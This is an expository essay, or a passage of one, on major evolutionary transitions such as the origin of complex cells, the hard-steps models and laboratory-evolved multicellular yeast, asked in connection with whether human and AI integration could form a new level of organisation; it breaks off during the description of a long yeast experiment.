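# Complexity Transitions and Technological Acceleration: Can Integration Produce New Levels of Organisation and Intelligence?

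## The claim and the concepts behind it

In a major evolutionary transition, units that once lived or reproduced alone come to do so only as parts of a larger whole, or living things begin to store and pass on information in a new way. The first complex cells arose when two microbes merged. Animals, plants and fungi descend from single cells that stayed together after dividing. Ants and honeybees live in colonies whose workers mostly leave the breeding to a queen. Some authors argue that another transition is under way, or will come soon, with people, their machines and AI systems as the parts.

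Integration is growth in the number, speed or strength of the connections through which units depend on and influence one another. The strongest form of the argument is that human integration has increased since people first settled in villages, and is now increasing faster because computer networks and AI systems carry a rising share of communication and decisions. On this view, further integration will at some point produce a whole that differs in kind from its parts, with an organisation and an intelligence that no person or program inside it has. Those who expect this soon often point to growth curves that would reach infinity at a finite date, the so-called singularity.

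Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) trace the comparison between a society and a living body to the philosopher Herbert Spencer and the biologist Jakob von Uexküll in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject. Later scholars largely discredited the comparison, but it came back in a wave of publications over the last two decades. The contributors to the issue disagree widely. Paul Rainey suggests that humans and AI might one day form a higher-level organism together, while Daniel McShea gives four reasons to think that no human transition has happened, is happening or is likely any time soon. Carmel and colleagues call the field "still largely speculative".

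Three claims about integration are easily confused. The mildest is that it yields new organisation, such as a division of labour, shared infrastructure or new levels of control. One example is what the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin called a "metasystem transition", in which a new level of control appears over several formerly separate systems. Few people would deny that cities and supply chains are organised in ways that villages were not. A bolder claim is that integration yields new intelligence, so that the whole solves problems that no member could solve alone. Testing this requires comparing the performance of the whole with that of its best member, and with that of the same members working unconnected. The strictest claim is that integration forms a new individual, a whole that reproduces, varies and undergoes natural selection in its own right.

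Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A stock exchange is a new organisation, and it arguably prices shares better than any single trader could, but it does not reproduce. A lichen, a partnership between a fungus and an alga, can reasonably be considered a new individual, but nobody thinks it is more intelligent than its parts.

### The list of major transitions

The standard list of major transitions comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Its eight entries run from the first molecules that copied themselves inside compartments to human societies with language. *What are the major transitions?* (Herron 2021) points out that they deliberately left out flight, vision, warm-bloodedness and the move onto land, so the list is not meant to cover the most important events in the history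 of life.

They described what the eight transitions had in common in two ways. In many cases, units that could replicate independently before the transition could afterwards replicate only as part of a larger whole. They also described the transitions as changes in how living things store and transmit information. Division of labour among the parts also recurred.

Twenty years later, Szathmáry (2015) revised the list in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*. He removed sex as a separate entry because mating pairs do not become parts of a further level or give rise to new mating pairs, and he treated it as one stage in the origin of complex cells. He also folded the origin of chromosomes into the origin of protocells, the first cell-like compartments, and added plastids, the photosynthetic structures of plants and algae, which descend from bacteria that a larger cell engulfed.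 The revised list has seven entries. Szathmáry also divided each transition into the formation, maintenance and later transformation of the larger unit, and he set apart "limited" transitions, in which a new unit formed and lasted but its descendants did not diversify greatly.

### A new way to pass on information, or a new individual

The two descriptions apply to different events. Before the genetic code existed, RNA probably served as both gene and enzyme, so the same molecule had to be good at both being copied and driving chemical reactions. The code let proteins take over the chemistry. This greatly changed how heredity worked, but on most accounts no free-living units merged. Human language similarly lets people pass on knowledge, but they still reproduce as individuals.

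A transition in individuality is a narrower kind of major transition, in which the larger whole reproduces and natural selection acts on it. The philosopher Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, defines it as a change in the hierarchical level at which natural selection operates on a population. Her definition does not depend on any particular level or material, so a firm or a group of machines could qualify in principle. It would have to vary, inherit and reproduce, like anything else that evolves by natural selection.

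Szathmáry keeps both descriptions and calls the double approach "a feature rather than a bug". In *The Major Transitions in Evolution – a philosophy-of-science perspective*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) reconstructs the reason, which is that new individuals often cannot be completed without new forms of inheritance. A multicellular body, for example, needs liver cells to produce more liver cells, although every cell carries the same genes, so it needs a way to pass on a cell's type as well as its DNA. Okasha nevertheless prefers the narrow definition because it avoids the unclear notion of a "way" of transmitting information and gives the best hope that the events on the list are objectively alike. The table shows how the narrow definition changes the list, following Okasha and Herron, who also prefers it.

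| 1995 list | 2015 revision | New individual, narrowly defined? |
|---|---|---|
| Free molecules to molecules in compartments | Protocells | Yes |
| Separate genes to chromosomes | Part of protocells | Yes |
| RNA as gene and enzyme to DNA and protein | Genetic code and translation | No |
| Simple cells to cells with a nucleus | Eukaryotic (complex) cells | Yes |
| Asexual to sexual populations | Part of eukaryotic cells | No, or at most partly |
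| Not listed | Plastids | Yes |
| Single cells to animals, plants and fungi | Multicellularity | Yes |
| Solitary animals to colonies with non-breeding castes | Eusocial animal societies | Yes |
| Primate societies to human societies with language | Societies with natural language | No |

The last row matters most for claims about people and machines. It is the only human entry on the list, and it is included because of how humans pass on information. It fails the test for individuals, so the list is a weak precedent for a new human individual.

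### Mergers of relatives and mergers of strangers

In a review of the 1995 book, the biologist David Queller divided the transitions into two kinds, fraternal and egalitarian. In a fraternal transition, the units that join are alike, usually because they are close kin, such as cells in a body or insects in a colony. An egalitarian transition joins unlike units, as when two different microbes became one complex cell.

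Queller's *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* describes the different advantages from which the two sorts start. In the fraternal case, similar units gain at first from scale alone. A division of labour comes later and can extend to reproduction, so that most members stop breeding. Kinship keeps conflict down. In the egalitarian case, unlike units gain from a division of labour at once, because each brings something the other lacks. Neither gives up reproducing, and their mutual dependence keeps conflict down.

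Kinship does this by simple arithmetic, known as Hamilton's rule. The biologist Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, states it for a potential helper in a family. Natural selection favours helping when

b × r(sib) > c × r(off)

where b is the number of extra siblings that the help produces, c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, and the two r terms are the helper's genetic relatedness to its siblings and to its own offspring. In a body grown from a single cell, both r terms equal 1. In a family founded by one mother and one father who mate for life, both equal one half. Either way they cancel, and helping pays whenever b exceeds c.

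Insect families still have more internal conflict than bodies do. Cells in a young body are genetically identical, so they have no conflicting genetic interests until mutations arise, some of which cause cancer. In insect families, Bourke argues, conflict over who replaces the founding queen existed from the start. In ants, bees and wasps, workers can also lay unfertilised eggs that become males, which puts their interests at odds with the queen's. In some species workers stop one another from doing so, which biologists call worker policing.

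Unrelated partners cannot gain by giving up their own reproduction for each other's. A fungal cell in a lichen, for example, can never give rise to an algal cell. Szathmáry holds that cooperation between such partners depends on fairness in reproduction, meaning that they copy themselves in step, as genes on the same chromosome do, and neither can multiply at the other's expense. Biologists describe the general problem as one of multilevel selection, which is natural selection acting at once among groups and among the members within each group. A new individual becomes stable when selection among the groups outweighs selection within them. People and AI systems are units of different kinds, so a whole made of both would need something that serves the same purpose as synchronised copying.

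### Is it one list or several?

The 1995 list of transitions has had critics from the beginning. In *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, McShea and Simpson (2011) start from the ancient idea of a Great Chain of Being, which ranks creatures from lowest to highest. If that ranking reflects something real, some measurable quantity should rise at every step, and that quantity would give the list "theoretical unity". They conclude that the list has no such unity and that biologists have tolerated the inconsistency for long enough.

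The philosophers O'Malley and Powell (2015), in *Major problems in evolutionary transitions*, add that the framework overlooked some very large events, above all the filling of the atmosphere with oxygen by photosynthetic microbes. They want metabolism, the way organisms obtain and use energy, to be central to the explanation. In *Problems with major transitions*, part of a later exchange with Herron, they object that the list lumps together events that happened once, such as the acquisition of mitochondria (the structures that power complex cells), and events that happened repeatedly, such as the origin of multicellularity, which arose more than 20 times by Szathmáry's count. They argue that a theory of regularities can explain little about something that happened once. They also think that any sequence that begins with molecules and ends with human communication will encourage people to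 read evolution as an ascent, even if its proponents say otherwise.

Defenders have answered in two incompatible ways. Szathmáry replies that nobody claimed every transition had every feature, and that it is enough for the entries to share a set of recurring features. Herron concedes that the list lacks unity and would cut it down, removing the genetic code and language but adding neglected cases such as lichens and the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised animals that looks like a single jellyfish. On one-off events, he notes that nobody knows whether complex cells would have arisen elsewhere if they had not arisen where they did.

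O'Malley and Powell object that Herron's rule would count thousands, perhaps millions, of obscure mergers as transitions, and that the framework would lose most of its appeal as a result. This is a fair objection if the aim is to explain how the living world came to look as it does. But Herron's rule is better for judging whether something new is an individual, because a candidate can fail it. Judging by importance doesn't help with a transition that may still be in progress, because its consequences have not happened yet.

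It is also difficult to predict the next transition from the earlier ones. The number of nested levels of life has increased over time, but Okasha points out that the earliest life had the fewest levels possible, so random change alone would have raised the number. Most bacterial lineages have never gone through a transition. Groups that cooperate moderately may be stable and need not be heading toward a transition. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, adds that simpler forms usually go on living beside more complex ones. The record therefore shows that mergers can happen, but not that more cooperation or closer contact tends to bring them about.

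### Emergence and self-organisation

When people say that a whole "differs in kind" from its parts, they usually have emergence in mind. An emergent whole has properties or behaviour that its parts lack and that are hard to predict from the parts taken singly. The classic statement of this idea is the physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone who knew those laws could therefore reconstruct the world from them.

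In one of his examples, the nitrogen atom in an ammonia molecule flips back and forth through a triangle of hydrogen atoms tens of billions of times a second, so the molecule has no lasting orientation. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly. A sugar molecule, with some 40 atoms, is either left-handed or right-handed and in practice stays that way. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but a chemist needs the concept of "handedness" to describe sugar and not ammonia.

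In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defined the idea more exactly. A pattern is weakly emergent if it follows entirely from the parts and their rules, but can be derived only by working through the process step by step, as a simulation does. The usual example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each "live" or "dead". At each step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. None of the rules is about movement, but a shape of five live squares called the "glider" reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps, and so moves across the grid.

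Strong emergence is much more contested. A strongly emergent property would not follow from the parts even in principle, and it would have causal powers of its own. David Chalmers has argued that consciousness is the one clear case. Jaegwon Kim objected that if the physical parts already suffice to cause an effect, the extra power is redundant. The claim about integration doesn't depend on resolving this dispute. An intelligence that arose from millions of connected people and machines might be fully explicable by its parts and still surprise everybody. But weak emergence is common, and even traffic jams have it, so calling a network emergent does little to show that it is intelligent.

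Self-organisation is order that arises from local interactions, without a plan or controller. For example, ants leave a scent as they walk and tend to follow the stronger trail. If there are two routes to food, ants on the shorter one get back sooner, so that trail builds up scent faster and draws more ants. Soon nearly the whole colony uses the short route, although no ant has compared the two. It is unsettled how far such processes explain the growth of complexity in general. *Explaining Complexity* quotes the biologist Deborah Gordon's remark that there may one day be a general theory of complex systems, "but we don't have one yet".

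Self-organised order need not last or improve. A thin layer of oil heated from below arranges itself into neat cells of rising and sinking liquid, but the cells vanish when the heat goes off and leave no descendants. Corning and Szathmáry (2015) review the many non-Darwinian theories of complexity and offer a Darwinian one instead. They give a major causal role to synergy, the effects that parts produce together and could not produce apart. On this view, joint effects must bring an advantage for natural selection to act on.

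### How connection alone can change a system

A simple piece of mathematics shows why people expect integration to bring sudden change. Take a large number of nodes and link pairs of them at random, so that each node has c links on average. Let S be the share of all nodes that belong to the largest connected cluster. A node stays outside that cluster only if none of its links leads into it. On average cS of its links do lead there, and since the links fall at random, the chance that the actual number is zero is e^(−cS). The share of nodes inside is whatever remains:

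S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation, and a second solution appears only when c is greater than 1. Below that point, the largest cluster is a negligible fraction of a large network. Above it, S rises quickly, to about 0.18 at c = 1.1, 0.58 at c = 1.5 and 0.80 at c = 2. In a network of a million nodes, 250,000 links (c = 0.5) leave a largest cluster of a few dozen nodes. Tripling the number of links to 750,000 (c = 1.5) increases the largest cluster to about 580,000 nodes. S rises continuously from zero, but someone who watched only the size of the largest cluster as links were added would see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden, large increase.

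So a steady rise in integration can bring an abrupt change in the whole. In this case, however, the change adds very little organisation. Every node still does the same thing, with no division of labour, nothing reproduces, and a disease would cross the cluster as easily as a useful idea. Szathmáry discusses a similar case in chemistry, networks of peptides (short chains of amino acids) that help to produce one another. Recent calculations suggest these networks could form more readily than researchers used to think. Even so, they could evolve only to a limited degree, and only once compartments enclosed them. Connections can form easily, but they do not by themselves provide boundaries, specialised parts or a means of reproduction.

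### Five questions for every case

The cases that follow range from microbes to collectives of AI agents, and the same five questions apply to each.

1. Which units joined? Relatives and strangers face different problems, and in some cases it is not obvious what the units are.
2. What does the whole do that the parts cannot? An answer needs a comparison with the parts working separately, since a large group often outperforms a small one merely by being large.
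3. Does the whole reproduce, does natural selection act on it, or does it control its parts? A whole may do only one of these. A government controls its citizens without producing baby governments.
4. What holds conflict among the parts in check? Kinship, policing and synchronised copying are the known biological answers.
5. Was the change gradual or abrupt? The answer can depend on what one measures: in the random network, the number of links grows smoothly while the largest cluster seems to come from nowhere.

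## The first complex cells: a merger of two microbes

Bacteria and archaea, together called prokaryotes, are single-celled organisms without a nucleus. They look alike under a microscope but differ in their membranes and in how they copy and read their genes. All other life, from amoebae to people, consists of eukaryotic cells, which keep their DNA in a nucleus. Nearly all eukaryotic cells also contain mitochondria, small compartments that make ATP, the molecule cells use for energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria. The origin of the eukaryotic cell was therefore an egalitarian transition in Queller's sense, a union of unrelated partners with different abilities. It is the closest biological precedent for a union of humans and AI.

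*Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (Lane, 2011) points out that prokaryotes had already evolved rudimentary versions of most features of complex cells. Some have internal membranes, straight chromosomes or a simple internal skeleton, and a few have other cells living inside them. No known prokaryote has all the features of complex cells. The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes had a nucleus, sexual reproduction, a moving skeleton, an internal transport system and mitochondria.

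### From lodger to organelle

Genome comparisons suggest that the host was an archaeon, and more recent ones place it in or near the Asgard group. Its partner was a bacterium, probably one that could live with or without oxygen. Nobody knows how the bacterium got in. Amoebae swallow their prey, but no known archaeon can do this. Lane argues that because biologists have found two cases of prokaryotes living inside other prokaryotes, entry must be possible by some other route, even if it is extremely rare.

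The partnership probably began with an exchange of products. On one well-known account, the hydrogen hypothesis, the archaeon lived on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, which the bacterium gave off as waste. The bacterium's descendants began supplying the host with ATP only later.

Stray DNA from the bacteria then ended up in the host's chromosomes. Once the host could make a protein and deliver it to the bacteria, they no longer needed their own copy of the gene. Bacteria that lost these spare copies could multiply faster than others in the same host, so smaller genomes spread. Today mitochondria import more than a thousand proteins. In single-celled eukaryotes, their genomes have between 6,000 and 77,000 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), while a free-living bacterium has millions. At some point the bacteria lost the ability to live and reproduce alone.

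The host saved energy each time the bacteria inside it lost a gene outright. Lane imagines a cell containing 200,000 bacteria, each with 4,000 genes. If each bacterium could do without 200 of those genes, the cell would save about 50 trillion ATP a day by making less protein. It could use that energy for something else, such as a moving skeleton.

Two sets of genes in one cell can still conflict. A mitochondrion that copied itself quickly but made little ATP would become more common inside the cell while harming it. The main safeguard, according to Bourke, is that offspring inherit their organelles from only one parent, which in humans is the mother. Mitochondria from different families then rarely share a cell, so there is little variation for selection to act on within it. The transfer of genes also helps, because the nucleus now holds most of the instructions for building a mitochondrion.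 Conflict still occurs in some plants, where mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making pollen, which usually does not carry mitochondria to the next generation. Nuclear genes that restore pollen production have also evolved.

### Did mitochondria pay for complexity?

In *The energetics of genome complexity*, Lane and Martin (2010) argued that the merger made complex cells possible by removing a limit on energy. A cell needs very little energy to keep a gene but much more to make protein from it, and making protein uses most of a growing microbe's energy. A cell with more energy per gene can therefore support more genes and try out more new ones. Lane's 2011 paper sets out the calculation, using averages from 55 prokaryote samples and 12 samples of single-celled eukaryotes. A picowatt is a trillionth of a watt, and a femtowatt is a thousandth of a picowatt.

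| | Average bacterium | Average single-celled eukaryote |
|---|---|---|
| Power per gram | 0.19 watts | 0.06 watts |
| Mass of one cell | 2.6 picograms | 40,100 picograms |
| Power per cell | 0.49 picowatts | 2,286 picowatts |
| Number of genes | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Power per gene | 0.1 femtowatts | 115 femtowatts |

The eukaryote has over 1,000 times more power per gene than the bacterium, and about 4,600 times more if the bacterium also has to support 20,000 genes. Nearly all of this difference comes from the eukaryote's larger size, but the bacterium produces more power per gram. This raises the question of why bacteria did not grow larger.

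Lane's answer depends on geometry. Bacteria make ATP at their outer membrane. If a bacterium became 25 times larger in every direction, its surface would increase 625-fold but its volume about 15,000-fold. One copy of the genome can serve only a limited volume, so the enlarged cell would need about 15,000 copies but would have only 625 times as much ATP to run them. Energy per gene would fall by a further factor of 25, bringing the total gap to about 115,000. For a bacterium as big as a large amoeba, 50 times larger in every direction, the gap is 230,000. The often-repeated claim that mitochondria allowed a 200,000-fold expansion comes from this calculation.

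Real giant bacteria fit the prediction quite well. *Epulopiscium*, which lives in the guts of surgeonfish and grows to 0.6 millimetres, carries up to 200,000 copies of its full genome close to its outer membrane, and its interior is fairly inactive. Those copies total 760 billion base pairs, while 200,000 stripped-down mitochondrial genomes in a large eukaryote total about 6 billion. The eukaryote can therefore make ATP throughout its interior, with a few genes beside each membrane to regulate it, and still have capacity for a large nuclear genome. Lane stresses that this made complexity possible but did not cause it.

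The evolutionary biologists Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov have disputed this argument since 2015. They found that the energy a cell needs to reproduce rises roughly in proportion to its volume, in prokaryotes and eukaryotes alike, with no jump between the two. *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017) added that eukaryotes do not have vastly more ATP-producing membrane than their outer surface could hold, and that membrane area does not seem to limit ATP production anyway. A gene uses more ATP in a large cell, because the cell needs more copies of each protein, but it accounts for a smaller share of the cell's total energy use. If natural selection responds to that share, large cells can add genes more easily than small ones, and the energy per gene in Lane's table is the wrong measure.

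Researchers then disputed the quality of the data. Gerlitz and colleagues (2018), in *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, checked 80 of the 246 published values that Lynch and Marinov had used, and reported that more than half were altered from the cited sources or missing from them. Lynch and Marinov (2018), in *Response to Martin and colleagues*, replied that they had already addressed this and that their conclusions had not changed. *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* notes that Lane and Martin's own sample is small.

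The latest dispute is over how much ATP to count for making an amino acid, the building block of proteins. Lynch and Marinov count 23.5 ATP, plus the 4 ATP needed to attach it to a protein. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* (Martin, 2025) estimates about 0.29 for the gut bacterium *E. coli*, based on growth measurements from the 1970s. The figures differ because Lynch and Marinov include the ATP that a cell could have obtained by burning the raw materials instead. Martin objects that a growing cell needs amino acids and cannot also burn the same molecules. At 23.5 ATP per amino acid, *E. coli* would have to get 96 ATP from each molecule of glucose, but the maximum is about 27.

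Martin seems to be right about the energy budget of a whole cell, which cannot use more ATP than its food provides. His claim that the error invalidates every evolutionary conclusion drawn from these calculations is less clearly right. Lynch and Marinov applied the same figure to all the species they compared, so a uniform overestimate would change the estimated amounts of ATP but should leave the trend with cell size much as it was.

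Martin's estimate of what mitochondria contributed is also far lower than the 2010 figure. He calculates that the first symbionts could have doubled the host's ATP supply, provided that the host had previously built its own food from carbon dioxide by a particular chemical route and then acquired the symbionts' genes for living on amino acids taken from its surroundings. This does not rule out a much larger effect later. Lynch has since answered, and *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* replies to him, so the dispute is still open. Both sides' figures show that eukaryotes do not get more power out of each gram of cell. It is still unknown whether a large, complex cell could have evolved without mitochondria, or whether pooling energy was the reason this merger led to complexity.

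### A threshold in gene length

In *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of the transition in genes instead of energy. They collected the lengths of almost 150 million genes from 33,627 genomes and of 55 million proteins from 9,913 species. After filtering, 6,519 species had usable data on both.

In most species, gene lengths form a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. This pattern is expected if genes grow by repeated multiplication, for example when part of a gene is duplicated. In a model built on this idea, average gene length grows exponentially over evolutionary time.

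Protein length keeps pace only up to a point. Cells read three base pairs for each amino acid, so a gene that consists entirely of coding sequence has three times as many base pairs as its protein has amino acids. Bacteria and archaea follow this rule closely. Once the average gene exceeds about 1,500 base pairs, however, the average protein stays at around 500 amino acids. The extra length is noncoding DNA, which cells do not translate into protein but can use to regulate genes or to make several proteins from one gene. If L is the average gene length, the noncoding share ρ is roughly

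ρ = 0 when L is at most 1,500

ρ = 1 − 1,500/L when L is greater than 1,500

The average human gene has 68,287 base pairs, about 98% of them noncoding. ρ is zero below a critical point and then rises steeply but without a jump, like the largest cluster in a random network. Physicists call this a second-order phase transition. Muro and colleagues attribute it to a search problem. In their account, longer proteins offered better control over genes, but the number of possible sequences grew until evolution could hardly find new ones that worked, and noncoding DNA provided a way around this problem.

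The model also produces a date for the origin of eukaryotes. It starts with an average gene of 554 base pairs in the last common ancestor of all life, 3,600 million years ago. At a growth rate of about 0.1% per million years, the average reaches 1,500 base pairs by 2,600 million years ago. This is within the range of 2,900 to 2,300 million years ago that Muro and colleagues cite, but earlier than other evidence suggests. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, date the oldest generally accepted eukaryotic fossils to about 1,650 million years ago. They also estimate that complex cells needed at least a trace of oxygen, which became a lasting part of the atmosphere only 2,400 to 2,200 million years ago. Neither point rules out the earlier date, since fossils give only a minimum age and some places may have had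 oxygen earlier.

The bigger limitation is that all the data come from living species. Muro and colleagues compare this to reconstructing a race from a photo of the finish, and they acknowledge that their model leaves out the splitting of species. The model also leaves out the merger itself. Some protists (single-celled eukaryotes) and many single-celled fungi fall on the bacterial side of the threshold, although they are otherwise eukaryotic. *Protein length distribution is remarkably uniform across the tree of life*, a survey of 2,326 species, supports the idea that protein length varies little, but the median protein is longer in eukaryotes (353 amino acids) than in bacteria (270). The change in gene structure is therefore well supported, but its explanation and date are much more tentative.

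### Mergers that happened later

The ancestor of plants and most algae took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Mills and colleagues describe a second case, the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora*, which acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. In 2024, Coale and colleagues reported that a marine alga, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, has an organelle that turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. They named it the nitroplast. *Living together*, a review of such partnerships, counts it as the fourth organelle known to have come from a bacterium, after mitochondria and the two photosynthetic ones.

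The nitroplast comes from a fairly young merger. According to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, the partners have evolved together for about 91 million years. Each algal cell contains a single nitroplast, which divides in step with the cell. The nitroplast has lost the genes for photosynthesis, so it gets its carbon from the alga, and it imports proteins that the alga's nucleus encodes. Even so, algae in the laboratory can lose it when researchers supply them with nitrogen. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* calls the nitroplast an "early-stage" organelle and notes that the evidence comes from one of as many as eight related lineages.

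Researchers can now start such a partnership themselves. Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, injected bacteria into the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus*. When they used *E. coli*, the fungus walled the bacteria off. Another species, which lives naturally in related strains of the fungus, got into a few of the fungus's spores. The researchers repeatedly selected the spores that carried bacteria, and over the generations, as the fungus accumulated mutations, the pair grew much better together. In a follow-up, Gassler, Giger and colleagues (2025), in *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium*, implanted a free-living bacterium with no history of living in fungi. At first it multiplied so fast that it harmed the fungus and set off an immune response, but later it did little damage.

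These cases make several steps of the original merger look repeatable, including synchronised division and the import of proteins. But in the fungus experiments, researchers got the bacteria through the cell wall and then chose which spores would reproduce. In all of these later mergers, the host was already a eukaryote, with a skeleton and transport system that the first host lacked, so none of them repeats the merger of two prokaryotes.

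### One success in four billion years

All known eukaryotes descend from one ancestor, so the merger that produced them seems to have succeeded only once. The simplest explanation is that it was extremely unlikely. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, show how small the odds could be. If a transition needs N features to be in the right state at once, and each has two possible states, the rate falls as 2^(−N), which is about one in a trillion for 40 features. But the calculation assumes that the features have to come together by chance, and natural selection can often preserve them one at a time.

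The physicist Brandon Carter reached a similar conclusion in 1983 from timing alone. Humans appeared when the Sun was about halfway through its life of roughly ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why the time it takes for intelligent observers to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it typically took much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that it typically takes much longer, and that we are one of the rare cases in which observers evolved in time. The delay would come from a few "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available.

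Suppose there are n such steps, which must happen in order, and that step i has a small, constant chance λᵢ of happening in any year. The chance that all of them have happened by time t is approximately

P(t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Now consider only the planets where all the steps happened before a deadline T. The λ terms cancel, and the last step comes on average at

T × n / (n + 1)

with the earlier steps spread evenly before it. One hard step would put us at the halfway point, which is roughly where Carter thought we were. Later work suggests that plants, at least, will die out in one to two billion years, long before the Sun does, so that 70 to 80% of the available time has already passed. At 80%, the formula gives four steps. The cancellation also means that the timing says nothing about how hard each step was, provided it was hard. A one-in-a-thousand step and a one-in-a-trillion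 step would leave the same record.

Mills and colleagues found that six of eight published lists of hard steps include the origin of eukaryotes. The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans, and they are spaced fairly evenly in time, as the hard-steps model predicts. But Mills and colleagues also offer several reasons why a step might look unique without being improbable.

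Other mergers may have happened, but their descendants died out. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and disappeared a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as the product of a separate merger. Some of the oldest fossils that resemble eukaryotes could come from other unions of archaea and bacteria.

The first lineage to succeed may also have kept others from succeeding. It may have taken over the available food and space, so that later attempts, which would have worked poorly at first, could not compete. Or it may have changed the environment in ways that it could survive but newcomers could not. Mills and colleagues call this "pulling up the ladder", a phrase they take from earlier work. The clearest example is life itself, which probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to get started and later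 added oxygen to the air.

Lane had already argued against this reply in the case of eukaryotes. Prokaryotes and small eukaryotes still compete in many habitats without driving each other to extinction. Cells of intermediate complexity also have plenty of room, since more than a thousand species of simple protists live without working mitochondria. The ancestors of all these protists had mitochondria and lost them, though biologists once thought the protists were survivors from before the merger. If cells that never had mitochondria could easily have evolved into that niche, Lane argues, some should still be there. This is a good reason to doubt that eukaryotes wiped out every rival. It is a weaker argument against the idea that they prevented new rivals from getting started, because a half-formed partnership would be much easier to outcompete than an established species.

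Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by the slow change of the planet. Complex cells could not arise until there were traces of oxygen, and humans need more than half of today's level, which the atmosphere has held reliably for only the last 9% or so of Earth's history. They propose testing this explanation against Carter's model, which they do not claim to have disproved, by looking at the atmospheres of distant planets. If oxygen-rich air is common on older Earth-like planets, the early steps cannot have been very hard.

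The two views lead to very different expectations about a transition that has not happened yet. Every step that led to us must have succeeded, however unlikely it was, because otherwise we would not be here, but our existence does not guarantee the next step. If that step is as hard as Carter's, it will probably never happen on Earth. If Mills and colleagues are right, it could happen fairly soon after the necessary conditions are in place, and the practical problem is to find out what those conditions are. The origin of eukaryotes is compatible with both views.

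## Multicellular life evolved in the laboratory

Multicellular life has arisen at least 25 times, according to an estimate in Scientific American's *Test Tube Yeast Evolve Multicellularity*, while the merger that produced complex cells seems to have succeeded only once. Multicellularity is a fraternal transition, meaning that relatives unite, and its first steps are easy enough that biologists can watch them happen in a test tube.

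### Yeast that stays together

Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. A mother cell grows a bud, which separates as a daughter cell. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, used gravity to select for clusters, which sink faster than single cells. They started ten populations from genetically identical yeast and grew them in shaken tubes of broth. Once a day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom 0.1 millilitres to fresh broth. After the first week they replaced the wait with ten seconds in a centrifuge.

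By the 60th transfer, branching clusters shaped like snowflakes had taken over all ten populations. They had a 34% advantage over single cells under selection for settling, but seemed to have a disadvantage of about 10% without it. The clusters form because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers after division. When the researchers separated the cells with enzymes, each one grew into a new snowflake, and separate cells never clumped together. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, a single mutation that disables the gene ACE2 can produce this form.

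The clusters also reproduce, by shedding branches that must grow for a while before they can shed branches of their own. To see whether selection could change this life cycle, Ratcliff and colleagues started nine new populations from one population of snowflakes and gave each 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle. After 35 more transfers, the yeast given only 5 minutes settled 20% faster than the rest, and its clusters grew to more than twice their earlier size before reproducing. A single cell has no cluster size at reproduction, so selection must have been acting on clusters.

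A simple division of labour also evolved. Yeast cells can kill themselves through apoptosis, a process the single-celled ancestor already had. In a cluster, a dead cell makes a weak point where a branch can break off. After 14 transfers, a detached branch was about 40% as large as its parent. After 60 transfers, there were more dead cells and detached branches were less than 20% as large as their parents, so a large cluster could release more offspring. To test whether cell death caused the change, the researchers chemically raised the death rate in an early strain from 0.2% to 2.7% of cells, and the branches came off smaller. Dying cells never made up more than 2% of any strain that evolved in the experiment.

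Other species and other pressures give similar results. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same procedure in a dairy yeast that diverged from baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Clusters appeared in all ten populations within about 70 generations. Single-celled algae are a better test than yeasts, which are fungi and may have inherited useful genes from multicellular ancestors. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, clusters evolved in two of five algal populations that lived with a predator for about 750 generations, and in none of the populations without one. The clustered algae stayed clustered for four years after the predators were gone. In *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*, algae in thickened liquid evolved into swimming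 groups that produce multicellular offspring.

### From microscopic to visible

In 2018, Ratcliff's laboratory began a much longer experiment. Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) report its first 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations, in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*. They deleted ACE2, so all 15 populations formed snowflakes from the first day. Five populations needed oxygen, five could use it but did not need it, and five could not use it.

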